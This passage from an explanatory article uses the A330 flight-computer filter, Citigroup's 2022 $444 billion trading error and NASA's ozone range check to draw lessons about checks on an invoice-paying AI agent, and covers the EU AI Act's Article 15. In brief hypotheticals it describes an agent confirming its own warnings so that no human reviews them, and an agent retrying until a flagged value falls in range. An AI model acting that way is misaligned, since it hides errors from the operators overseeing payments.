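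Each flight computer also compared the results of two programs, much as in N-version programming. Both programs followed the same specification and accepted the second spike, so both commanded the nose down. They sampled the sensors at slightly different moments, and this difference raised an alarm about two seconds after the movement began. Another computer took over the controls, but it used the same rule and pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later. An invoice agent could similarly repeat an error if it switches to a backup model with the same faulty instruction.

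The filter failed because it treated a reading as trustworthy once a fixed time had passed. An agent system does much the same if it rejects one answer and accepts the retry without checking it, so retries need at least as much checking as first attempts.

The filter was otherwise very effective. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours where this gap had affected the flight path. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

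### 711 warnings about one order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the units field instead of the value field, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains what happened to the order.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
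| Basket created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits in the order system | $248 billion |
| Stopped on entry to the trading system | about $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Traders could override the order system's soft limits but not its hard ones. The system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports 65 hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A second window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

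The trader cancelled the rest of the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then, several European share indices had briefly fallen, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trading system had also sent 284 information alerts to a monitoring desk, which didn't pass them on. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of them, and that team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the cancellation.

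The hard limits automatically stopped more than half of the basket. The rest got through partly because no hard limit applied to the basket's total value, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The limit for a single order was $2 billion, and the mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so many could pass even though the total was more than 7,000 times too large. An invoice agent with a limit on each payment but none on the day's total has the same gap.

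Citigroup had also raised another control's threshold when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and didn't review whether the control was still effective. An operator who widens an invoice range during a busy month should set a date to review the change.

The soft warnings depended on a person reading them and recognising the mistake. Using an agent leaves the same weakness if a person still reviews its alarms, especially when most are false. One alarm comparing the total with the usual total would probably work better than hundreds of individual alarms. If the agent can confirm its own warnings, there may be no human review, so limits on large payments should be hard ones.

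### Low ozone readings over Antarctica

The previous cases involved errors that got past a check. In the early 1980s, a range check flagged readings that were correct.

The software that processed ozone data from NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite marked total ozone below 180 Dobson units as suspect. Scientists had never seen values that low over Antarctica in spring, where the normal level was around 300. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported from ground measurements that spring ozone at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third, a loss that became known as the ozone hole.

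NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings and kept them, contrary to the popular story that it deleted them and left nobody at NASA able to see the hole. Pawan Bhartia and others at NASA noticed a sudden increase in flagged values in 1984, while processing data from October 1983, and were already investigating when the British paper appeared. Because the software had kept the readings, NASA could use them to map the hole and confirm that it covered most of Antarctica.

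The delay had another cause. The NASA scientists compared the satellite data with figures from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units. The ground figures later turned out to be wrong, so the comparison had made correct satellite readings look like errors.

The lower limit depended on the assumption that future ozone levels would resemble past ones. An invoice agent's limits depend on the same kind of assumption, so the system should keep flagged results and show when they cluster. Ten flagged invoices from one supplier in a week could mean that the range is out of date. An agent that discards each flagged result and retries until a value falls inside the range would hide the change.

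### What rules require

Some industries already regulate checks of this kind. The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million, partly for breaking a rule that trading systems must prevent erroneous orders. When Airbus designed the A330, aviation rules required manufacturers to consider multiple and undetected failures, and to make failures with worse effects less likely. The gap in the A330's filter met this standard because the ATSB classed its effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and one occurrence in 28 million flight hours was within the permitted rate.

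Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. It doesn't require a second model or set a minimum detection rate. It also doesn't require redundant parts to fail independently, so a provider could arguably count a second copy of the same model as redundancy.

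These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems used in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so Article 15 wouldn't normally cover the invoice agent, but it would generally cover an agent that ranks job applicants.
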